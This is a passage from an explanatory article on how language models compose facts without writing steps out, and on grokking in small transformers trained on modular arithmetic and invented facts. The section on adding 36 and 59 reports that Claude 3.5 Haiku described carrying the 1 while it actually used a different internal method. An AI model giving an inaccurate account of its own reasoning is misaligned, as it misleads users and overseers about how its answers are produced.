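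The bridge entity appears late in wrong answers, which may explain the errors. By the time the network identifies Lennon, it may have already passed the layers that store the fact about his wife. To test this, the researchers took a state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue, so that it could use those layers again. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the word they chose.

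Those figures are generous because the researchers counted a success if any combination of layers produced the right answer. A 40-layer model has 780 combinations, so luck may explain some of the successes. In practice, nobody would know which combination to use. Still, many of the failures were evidently not due to missing knowledge.

Timing may not be the only problem. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou trace many failures to the stage where the network extracts the answer from a relation such as "mother" or "spouse". According to Pan and colleagues' description of the finding, the bridge entity can end up with a stronger signal than the correct answer. That would explain why a model answers "Denmark" when the correct answer is Denmark's capital.

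### Facts learned separately

Inventing facts excludes shortcuts more reliably than filtering real ones. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on facts about 693 fictional couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question of where the first person's spouse was born. They then asked the models that question about the other 243.

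The models knew the individual facts and could usually combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Storing the facts in the wrong order across layers can't fully explain this failure, because random storage would put about half of the pairs in the right order. Llama also failed when it was forced to learn the first fact in its lower layers and the second in higher ones.

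Llama did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document. Such a document lets the model learn a direct link from Russ to Showing, so this result is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. Llama also did better when both facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples. There it had to combine the facts but not find them in its weights.

The most convincing success came when Llama had to combine an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught it facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and asked who created her favourite language. Llama had already learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, Llama answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, well above chance. It could not have remembered these answers, because no text connected the invented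 facts to the real ones.

This is strong evidence that a language model can combine separately learned facts without writing anything down. It is also evidence that the ability is unreliable. The model could recall more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 65% if it had combined every pair it could recall.

Balesni and colleagues suspected that the problem was how the network represents the bridge entity. Fine-tuning teaches the network to produce "Hay" as an answer, but the second hop needs Hay as a starting point for another lookup, and the network may represent the two roles differently. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that the failure to combine newly learned facts persisted at every model size tested, which also suggests that a lack of capacity isn't the cause.

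*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested the suspicion directly by fine-tuning three models with seven or eight billion parameters on new facts, such as that a certain person was now a citizen of Japan. The models learned nearly all of these facts, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that relied on them, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. They correctly answered just over half of such questions when they already knew the facts involved.

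Shi then patched the model's internal state for "Japan" from the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" into the position where the question describes the person's country. On fill-in-the-blank questions, this raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 from 21–28% to about 55%. Patching in the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The neutral sentence doesn't mention heads of state, so the model must have retrieved the head of state after the patch.

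The network could therefore already perform the second hop. When Shi changed the training so that the description of the person's country produced roughly the same internal state as the word "Japan", Qwen2.5 answered 71% of the questions, without being trained on any two-hop questions. This explains the failure for bridge entities that a model already knows well, but it doesn't fully explain the case of Russ and Hay, in which the second fact was also new. Researchers can study that case more closely in small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts.

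### Larger models answering at once

Most of the models in these experiments are small by current standards. Brauer and colleagues tested two much larger ones, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as which letter comes last in the name of Haryana's capital. The capital of Haryana, a state in India, is Chandigarh, so the answer is "h". A shortcut is unlikely, since few people write about Haryana and the last letter of Chandigarh together. Without writing out any steps, DeepSeek answered 61% correctly and Kimi 69%, far more than they would have by guessing letters.

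Adding filler between the question and the answer raised these figures to 70% and 75%. The researchers could also often read the unwritten middle item, such as the name of the city, from the network's states at the filler. When the model answered correctly, this item was one of the two strongest words in 67% of DeepSeek's cases and 62% of Kimi's.

Models have more trouble with longer chains of facts. Brauer and colleagues cite a test by Ryan Greenblatt in which Gemini 3 Pro answered questions that join three facts. It got 18% right when it answered immediately and 34% when 300 counting tokens before the answer gave it more positions to compute over. Google doesn't publish the model's weights, so outside researchers can't check whether it worked out the intermediate facts. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3 Pro, and these scores may understate what current ones can do.

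### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked inside one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to study how it completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer is Austin, and the bridge entity is Texas.

The researchers trained a second network to approximate part of the original, which is hard to trace directly because a single unit in it often responds to several unrelated things. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes this replacement model, which uses 30 million units called features. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer.

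In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that makes the model name a capital. Together, the Texas features and this group made "Austin" the most likely next word. Another route led from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas, so the model was using a shortcut and a two-step route at the same time.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the Texas features stayed active, but Claude no longer answered with a capital.

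The researchers then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They ran the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the original sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. The researchers had inserted the features for California but not those for saying "Sacramento", so the model itself had to get from the state to its capital.

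This is about as direct as evidence for an unwritten step gets, but it comes from one sentence about a famous city. The researchers also pushed features beyond their natural levels, so the swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but not how much it normally contributes. They say their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

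Researchers using the same methods found a different kind of unwritten step in poetry. When Claude had to write a second line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it began the new line. Changing those features changed the line's last word. A model that predicts one token at a time can evidently still prepare for a later one, although the researchers found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

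### Adding 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does something else. It uses two routes in parallel:

- One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other works out only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

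Neither route is enough on its own, but together they give the answer. If "near 92" means roughly 88 to 97, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. When the estimate is too far off, this method should still get the last digit right but miss the answer by ten, giving a result such as 85 or 105.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues call this kind of arithmetic a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules that together produce an answer none of them could produce alone. No part of the network needs to carry the 1 in the sum, whereas in the Dallas sentence the model has to find the state before it can find the capital.

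When someone asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the 1, although it had used a different method to get the correct answer. It had learned to explain addition from text written by people, but it had learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights to improve its predictions.

The model also applies one of these partial rules to numbers that the text never presents as a sum, so the rules aren't simply remembered sums. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in a list of academic references, where the model was about to write the year of volume 36 of a journal. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

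Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step. When it completed a line of code that computes (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 made "9" a more likely answer, but other features represented the multiplication still to come, and the model answered "27".

Other partial rules work only when problems keep their usual form. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment on implicit arithmetic in which models ignored the order of the numbers even for operations where it matters. The models did well on problems that followed a fixed template and badly when the researchers shuffled the statements. A model that worked through the statements in sequence would have done well on the shuffled problems too.

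A model can also fail to combine two numbers after it has found both. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten (74) and carbon (6). When the model answered incorrectly, they could still read both numbers inside the network, but not the sum.

### Words and their roles

In a study that Yale publicised in October 2026, the Yale linguist Tom McCoy and colleagues found that a network's internal numbers are more structured than the loose mixture of associations that shortcuts and partial rules might suggest. McCoy compares the models to a pointillist painting, in which a pattern emerges only from a distance (Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026)).

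According to The Insider's *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста*, researchers hypothesized that a network stores each word together with its role in the sentence. They wrote a formula that builds internal states this way, fitted it to examples, and replaced the network's own states with the formula's. The results supported the hypothesis in all seven large models they tested. One of them, GPT-OSS, solved problems in logic, grammar, programming and arithmetic almost as well with the formula's states as with its own. The largest difference was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

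The researchers could also change a single role. In "The spy helped the smart poet", they moved "smart" from the poet to the spy, and the model behaved as if it had read "The smart spy helped the poet". Such changes worked about 90% of the time on average. The formula also worked for combinations of words and roles missing from the examples used to fit it, so the models appear to follow a common rule for joining a word to a role.

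This matters for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's stricter definition of reasoning, which requires, among other things, sentence-like internal representations. McCoy's group provides evidence for approximate representations of this kind. But a network could accurately represent who helped whom and still use a shortcut to answer a question about them.

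## What is grokking, and why does generalisation come late?

Researchers usually look for circuits in a fully trained model, where they can no longer see how it answered before the circuits formed. They can study that earlier stage in small networks trained on arithmetic tables. Some of these networks memorise their training examples, do badly on new questions for a very long time, and then start getting the new questions right. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking, after a 1961 science fiction novel's verb for understanding something completely.

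### Division modulo 97

Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. It replaces every result with the remainder after division by 97, just as a 12-hour clock shows 15:00 as 3 o'clock. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 2 modulo 7, because 5 × 2 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the 9,312 possible divisions modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 12 comes after 11. The researchers compare the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku.

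The network's accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to become close to perfect. The average penalty on these unseen divisions, called the test loss, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. Engineers often stop training when the test loss gets worse, which in this case would have meant missing the improvement.

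The delay depends heavily on the size of the training set. Power and colleagues measured this on a problem related to cup-swapping, in which the network combines two rearrangements of five objects. When the training set contained between 25% and 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data made generalisation take 40% to 50% longer, while the time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out examples rose more or less together, so there was no grokking. For some formulas, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

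### Addition on a circle

High accuracy on new divisions doesn't show how a network gets the answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network does addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums, using weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The network generalised after about 10,000 steps. The researchers examined its weights and found an algorithm that it had learned during training.

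The algorithm treats numbers as angles. Picture the numbers from 0 to p − 1 spaced around a circle, with the number n at the angle 2πkn/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the sequence goes around the circle. To add two numbers, you add their angles, and passing a full turn takes care of the remainder automatically. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

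cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

For 5 + 6 modulo 7, the ordinary sum is 11, so the answer is 4. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51.4 degrees apart, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 6 at 308.6 degrees. These add up to 565.7 degrees, or one full turn plus 205.7 degrees, which is the angle for 4. The score of 4 is therefore cos 0, which is 1. Its neighbours 3 and 5 are 51.4 degrees away and score 0.62.

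In a larger system, the closest wrong answer scores almost as well as the right one. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives it more than 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. Each frequency puts different wrong answers close to the right one, so their scores tend to cancel, while the right answer gets 1 every time. Modulo 7, three frequencies are enough to leave all the wrong answers equally far behind:

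| Possible answer to 5 + 6 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any of them from its final scores made its answers much worse. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. A formula built from the five frequencies also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. This explanation is much more complete than the one for how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, although this network can only add numbers below 113.

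Like Othello-GPT, this network was trained only to predict the next token, in this case the one after an equals sign. It learned a single procedure that it applies to every pair of numbers, including pairs missing from its training data.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) repeated the experiment with multiplication modulo 113. The network memorised its training examples by about step 500 and generalised between steps 9,000 and 14,000. The similar timing was to be expected because, as Power and colleagues had pointed out, multiplication modulo a prime can be rewritten as addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. For a network that receives only arbitrary symbols, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is therefore the same task as addition modulo 6.

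### Gradual change before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could check how much of it was present earlier in training. They used two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the network's scores, so it shows how well the new circuit would do by itself. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests what is left on the training examples, so it shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers. The two measures divide training into three phases:

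- **Memorisation, up to step 1,400.** The network fits the training examples without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, from step 1,400 to step 9,400.** The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, so the network is coming to rely on the circuit. The ordinary training and test losses stay flat.
- **Cleanup, from step 9,400 to step 14,000.** Weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly drops.

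The jump therefore comes after the network has built most of the circuit, probably because the memorised solution also produces scores for unseen sums. Those scores are usually wrong, and the circuit can't determine the answer until they have shrunk.

By step 9,000, this network had already learned most of a general procedure. It still failed on new sums, so anyone who tested it then might have concluded that it had only memorised its training examples.

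Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Grokking*, report a similar cleanup in a 48-layer transformer. Early in training, attention heads throughout the network affected its answers. By the end, the researchers could skip the heads in the middle layers with almost no loss of accuracy, and a measure of the weights' complexity had fallen sharply. They conclude that simplification drives grokking. It could just as well be a result of grokking, since a network that has stopped using memorised answers no longer needs the parts that stored them.

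An important limitation of these measures is that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models. Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when a jump will come.

### How much of the jump comes from measuring accuracy?

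Accuracy can stay flat while a model steadily improves, because a question counts as correct only when the right answer is the most probable one. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that accuracy may still be zero if one wrong answer remains slightly more probable each time. A small further improvement could then raise accuracy to 100%.

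Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, show that this effect can produce an apparent case of grokking by itself. They trained a linear model, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, to copy the outputs of another linear model. An output counted as correct if its squared error was below a fixed threshold. Both the training loss and the test loss fell smoothly, but the test loss fell more slowly. If λ is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, and λ is less than 1, then late in training

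test loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √λ)².

With ten examples per input, the test loss is only about twice the training loss. With barely more examples than inputs (λ = 0.9), the test loss is about 380 times the training loss, so it passes the threshold much later. The accuracy curves then look just like grokking, although nothing in the model changes at that moment. Levi and colleagues conclude that a jump in accuracy need not mean that the model has moved from memorisation to understanding.

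They are right about that, but their linear model does not explain the arithmetic experiments. In Power and colleagues' main run, the test loss rose for a long time before it fell, whereas in the linear model it only falls. Nanda and colleagues also found one mechanism replacing another inside the network. So the choice of measure can make generalisation look more sudden than it is, but generalisation does still come late.

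### Memorising takes larger weights

Training can move a network away from a solution that already gets every training example right, because the training loss is still above zero. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 can reduce its loss by raising that to 0.999. This requires larger gaps between its scores, which usually takes larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights back down.

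Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training minimises as

prediction loss + α · ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the weight decay. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. If two circuits both fit the training data, training should gradually strengthen the more efficient one at the expense of the other.

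A circuit that memorises must store something for each example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a circuit that adds on a circle handles extra examples without changing. At some critical number of examples, the two are equally efficient. Above that number, training should favour the general circuit, and if that circuit is also slower to learn, the result is grokking. Varma and colleagues list why it is slower to learn as an open puzzle.

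They first tested the theory by measuring the efficiency of each kind of circuit. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, which have no rule to learn. As the theory predicts, memorising more examples took larger weights to produce the same scores, while the weights the general circuit needed did not depend on the size of the training set.

Varma and colleagues next tried to reverse grokking. They took a network that had learned addition modulo 113 from the whole table and continued training it on a small part of that table. When that part was above a critical size, the network stayed accurate on the rest of the table. Below that size, accuracy there fell almost to zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. They had predicted this too, because the critical size depends only on the two circuits' relative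 efficiency.

This is the best evidence for the theory, because the researchers predicted a surprising result in advance. It also shows that a network can lose a general procedure while still training on correct examples. "Understanding" is therefore a misleading word for what the network gained, since we would not expect someone who understands addition to forget it by practising fewer sums.

Varma and colleagues also looked for semi-grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy that might happen close to the critical size if neither circuit dominates. Only about six of 200 runs showed it clearly by the end of training. The theory allowed for semi-grokking but did not require it, and they suspect many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training, so this result adds much less support for the theory.

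### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency theory depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' million-step run used none. They explain in an appendix that they left it out to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the training data needed compared with most alternatives. It evidently helps a great deal, but it isn't always necessary. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, did not grok without some form of regularisation, a constraint that discourages overfitting.

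Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They speculate that grokking takes longer without weight decay because ordinary training has a weaker built-in tendency towards efficient circuits. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports a case that is harder to explain this way. A two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay grokked while the total size of its weights increased.

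Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that the network starts out "lazy". Its weights change so little that it behaves roughly like a linear model:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

Here f is the network's output for the input x, w₀ is its initial weights, w is its current weights, and ∇f measures how the output responds to small changes in the weights. In this phase, the network fits the training data by combining its random initial features, without learning new ones. The network will also do well on new examples if those features happen to suit the task. Otherwise, it generalises only after it enters a "rich" phase and learns better features.

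They tested the idea by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training data, so the network stays in the lazy regime longer. Raising the constant lengthened the delay, and lowering it could remove the delay. The same adjustment worked on the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, which makes the explanation much more credible than if it had worked only on a specially designed problem.

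Weight decay may still help to end the lazy phase. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution and a slow phase that leads away from it. It notes that without weight decay, the change tends to come later and be less sharp. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) says that the causal link between the size of the weights and late generalisation remains unclear.

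In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) suggest a more specific role for weight decay. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce its loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which makes it more confident without changing its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that the weight updates soon pointed largely in the direction that scales up the scores, which would explain why test accuracy does not change.

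If the scores keep growing, rounding errors eventually stop the learning. To turn scores into probabilities, the computer adds up their exponentials, and standard 32-bit arithmetic loses anything much smaller than a ten-millionth of the largest term. When the right answer's score is about 17 ahead of the others, their terms are lost from the sum. The loss for that example becomes exactly zero, and the example no longer trains the network towards the right answer.

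The researchers tried two remedies, both without weight decay. First, they replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, which avoids the rounding problem. Networks that had been stuck at chance accuracy then grokked, even as their weights grew. Second, they removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights. This eliminated the delay, and a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Weight decay has a similar effect because it shrinks the weights along the same direction at every step.

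This may also explain why some networks grok without weight decay and others do not. A larger training set is harder to memorise, so rounding should become a problem later, leaving the network more time to generalise. Power and colleagues' network trained on half of its table, while Nanda and colleagues' trained on only 30%. The two networks differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022) had earlier proposed that grokking without weight decay comes from periodic bursts of instability in the training algorithm. Prieto and colleagues think these bursts may help by preventing training from stopping completely.

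The long delay also depends on how the task presents its numbers, so it is not a property of modular addition itself. Prieto and colleagues replaced the separate symbol for each number with a random code of 14 binary digits, which made the examples harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together.

The efficiency theory mainly explains which solution a network ends up with under weight decay, while the other two explain why it can stay on the wrong one for so long. All three may be partly right. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple case of grokking in which the delay depends jointly on the starting weights, the strength of the pattern in the data, regularisation and the amount of data. It also warns that similar learning curves can have different causes.

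### A race that depends on model size

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) treats grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. Song and Ye trained small transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for various primes, with ten runs for each combination. They estimated how long memorising takes by timing each model on an equal amount of data with random answers. They compared this with the time the model took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions.

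Whether a model groks depends on how fast it memorises relative to how fast it generalises, not only on whether it is large enough to memorise its training set. For divisions modulo 113, Song and Ye estimate that memorising the training set takes about 55,000 parameters, but some larger models still generalised without any delay. Small models memorise slowly, so they can find the general solution first. As models get larger, memorising speeds up more than generalising does, and eventually it happens first.

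Grokking became consistent (all ten runs showed a delay) near the size at which the two times were equal. Across ten primes, the predicted sizes were in almost exactly the right order but typically about 48% too high.

Song and Ye then extended their formulas to larger primes, whose larger tables provide more training data. The formulas predicted that for primes above about 168, memorising would not consistently come before generalising at any model size. At 193, 197 and 199, at least one of the ten runs at every size they tried showed no delay, though this does not mean that the models failed to learn division. The predicted boundary was rough, since they still found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191.

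A successful prediction beyond the range of the original data is good evidence that the race between memorising and generalising matters. But researchers must take new measurements whenever the training settings change, and the formulas use the two speeds as inputs without explaining them. The time to generalise may also be affected by memorising during the same run.

### Keeping mirror-image sums together

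The most recent of these explanations, from October 2026, concerns how researchers divide the table into training and test examples. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) compare the settings of a network's weights that give a low loss on the training examples with those that give a low loss on the test examples. These two low-loss regions overlap only partly. In a network that groks, training first reaches a setting that works only for the training examples, and much later drifts into the overlap. If the regions were nearly the same, training would have few such settings to get stuck in. Tian and colleagues therefore call the mismatch between the regions the root cause, and say that weight decay and other training settings only affect the route to the overlap.

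Tian and colleagues' main experiment used addition modulo 97. In an ordinary random split, 5 + 6 might be in the training set while 6 + 5 is in the test set. They always kept mirror-image sums like these in the same set, without changing the network, the training settings or the number of examples. In ten runs, test accuracy stayed low and the network never grokked. Grokking gradually returned as they reduced the proportion of pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%.

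This can be explained simply, without the geometry. A random half of the table includes at least one version of about 75% of the sums, and a network that learns to ignore the order of the numbers can then answer the other version too. Keeping the two versions of each sum together reduces that coverage to 50%. Tian and colleagues similarly say that the effective information in the training set matters, not just its size.

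The experiment also helps check other explanations of grokking. The runs that never grokked still had bursts of instability, and a few frequencies still stood out slightly inside their networks, so neither sign guarantees that a network will generalise.

The claim about a root cause is harder to test, because nobody can map regions in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Tian and colleagues estimate the overlap indirectly, by counting how many combinations of training settings lead to memorisation and how many lead to generalisation, but those are the outcomes the theory is supposed to explain. Their networks may also have needed more time. Under different conditions, Nanda and colleagues' network did grok after training on 30% of its table, which covers about half of the sums in at least one order.

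Tian and colleagues conclude that grokking is a warning that the training data are too limited for the model, rather than evidence of a hidden ability. The warning is sensible, since larger training sets repeatedly shorten or remove the delay. But a shortage of data explains only why Nanda and colleagues' network took so long to generalise. The network still learned a procedure for adding pairs of numbers it had not seen in training.

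## Can grokking teach a transformer to combine facts?

A network has to memorize people's years of birth because, unlike sums in modular addition, they don't follow a rule. To answer "In what year was Barack's wife born?" without writing out any steps, it has to store who his wife is and when she was born, and also learn a general way to combine such facts. Small transformers can learn this if trained for long enough, but the method they learn works on only some of the facts they have stored.

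### An invented world of 40,000 facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations. They gave every entity 20 of the relations, each leading to another entity chosen at random. This produced 40,000 facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle". Every entity and relation had its own token, so the model could not guess an answer from a name.

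The model was an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on all 40,000 facts and on two-hop questions built from 38,000 of them (95%). Each question consisted of an entity and two relations, such as "Barack, wife, born", and the model had to give the final answer straight away. The in-distribution test used new questions built from the same 38,000 facts, and the out-of-distribution test used questions built from the other 2,000.

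In the main run, the training data contained 7.2 two-hop questions for each of the 38,000 facts. The model got over 99% of its training examples right after about 14,000 steps, but its best score on the in-distribution test up to then was 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, the in-distribution score was almost perfect. The out-of-distribution score was still zero after two million steps.

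The in-distribution result is good evidence that the model combined facts. The model had never seen the test questions, and because the links between entities were random, associating a question's first entity with its answer would rarely help. Larger models needed fewer training steps and two-token names slowed learning, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

### How the model reaches the second fact

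Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and a form of activation patching to trace the circuit the model learned. The lower layers look up the first fact, so that by layer 5 the internal state at "wife" represents Michelle. The state at "born" carries the second relation up to the same layer. The upper layers then combine the two and look up Michelle's year of birth.

To find out when this circuit formed, the researchers tested copies of the model saved at different points in training. They replaced the layer-5 state at the first relation with the state from a question that had a different first relation. This swap had little effect on the answer when the model had only just fitted its training data, but a large effect by the end of grokking. The model probably memorised each question as a whole at first and came to rely on the bridge entity later.

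The logit lens alone would have been misleading here, since the bridge entity was readable at layer 5 the whole time. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In these models, a token's state can't depend on later tokens, so the state at "wife" is the same whether the text stops there or continues with "born". Learning the single fact about Barack's wife is enough to make "Michelle" readable there. In the paper's version of the experiment, the lens showed the bridge entity 92% of the time while the model was still memorising.

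Ye and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. They moved the state at the first relation from one question into another, for example from "Barack, wife, born" into "Ana, brother, employer". If that state represents Michelle and the model uses it, the answer should be Michelle's employer, which neither question asked for. The test hardly ever worked during memorisation, but it did in the middle layers once the model could answer new questions. This result is hard to explain without a reusable representation of Michelle and a separate step that looks up an employer.

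### What the network has to store

Wang and colleagues explain the late change with the theory of circuit efficiency, in which weight decay gradually favours the solution that needs smaller weights. As a rough measure of size, they count the facts each solution has to store.

Memorising means storing the 40,000 facts and every two-hop answer separately. At 7.2 questions per fact, that is

40,000 + (7.2 × 38,000) = 313,600 items.

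The general circuit stores each fact once in the lower layers, and stores the facts that serve as a second hop again in the upper layers. That makes at most 80,000 stored items in total, however many questions there are.

The theory therefore predicts that more questions per fact will speed up generalisation. At 18 questions per fact, memorising takes 724,000 items, while the limit for the general circuit is still 80,000. In that run the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so generalisation was hardly delayed. Stronger weight decay also sped up grokking, as the theory predicts.

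When the researchers changed the number of entities but kept the ratio of questions to facts the same, the gap between fitting the training data and generalising stayed about the same. They present this as correcting the idea that grokking depends on a critical amount of data. The disagreement is smaller than it seems because the two experiments add data differently. In modular addition, the general circuit stays the same size as the training set grows. Here, doubling the number of entities doubles what both solutions have to store, so neither gains an advantage.

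More simply, the ratio also reflects the share of possible two-hop questions that the model has practised. The 38,000 facts can form about 722,000 such questions, so a ratio of 7.2 covers 38% of them and a ratio of 18 covers 95%. The more of them a model has practised, the sooner it can answer the rest. Power and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained on a larger share of an arithmetic table.

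### Facts the model has never had to combine

The circuit also explains why the model scored zero on the out-of-distribution test. Suppose a model has learned that Hay was born in Showing, but no training question used this fact as a second hop. Storing the fact in the lower layers is enough to answer "Hay, born", so nothing in training pushes the model to store a copy in the upper layers. If someone then asks where Russ's wife was born, the model reaches Hay at layer 5, but the later layers don't contain her birthplace. Wang and colleagues checked that the layer-5 states were correct on the questions the model failed.

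Both facts in those questions were unpractised, in that the model had learned each only on its own, so the test could not show which one caused the failure. Ye and colleagues tested the two cases separately. Some time after their model mastered the in-distribution questions, it also learned to answer questions in which only the first fact was unpractised, but it never learned to answer those in which the second fact was. When they then removed certain facts from the second position in the training questions but kept them in the first, the model failed on questions that needed those facts second, and its other answers were no worse.

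Ye and colleagues call the success with unpractised first facts illusory, because it depends on the model learning similar internal states for different routes to the same entity. That seems too harsh, since a general procedure ought to treat Michelle the same way whichever fact led to her. But the ability is fragile, since it appeared when the model had practised combining 80% of its facts and not at 50% or 30%.

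Zhang, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that the upper layers do very little with a single fact, because the lower layers have already found the answer and the upper ones only convert it into output. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers stopped the upper layers from attending to the entity in a single-fact question. But it fell almost to zero when they stopped those layers from attending to the first relation in a two-hop question, the position that holds the bridge entity. Training on single facts therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to look anything up.

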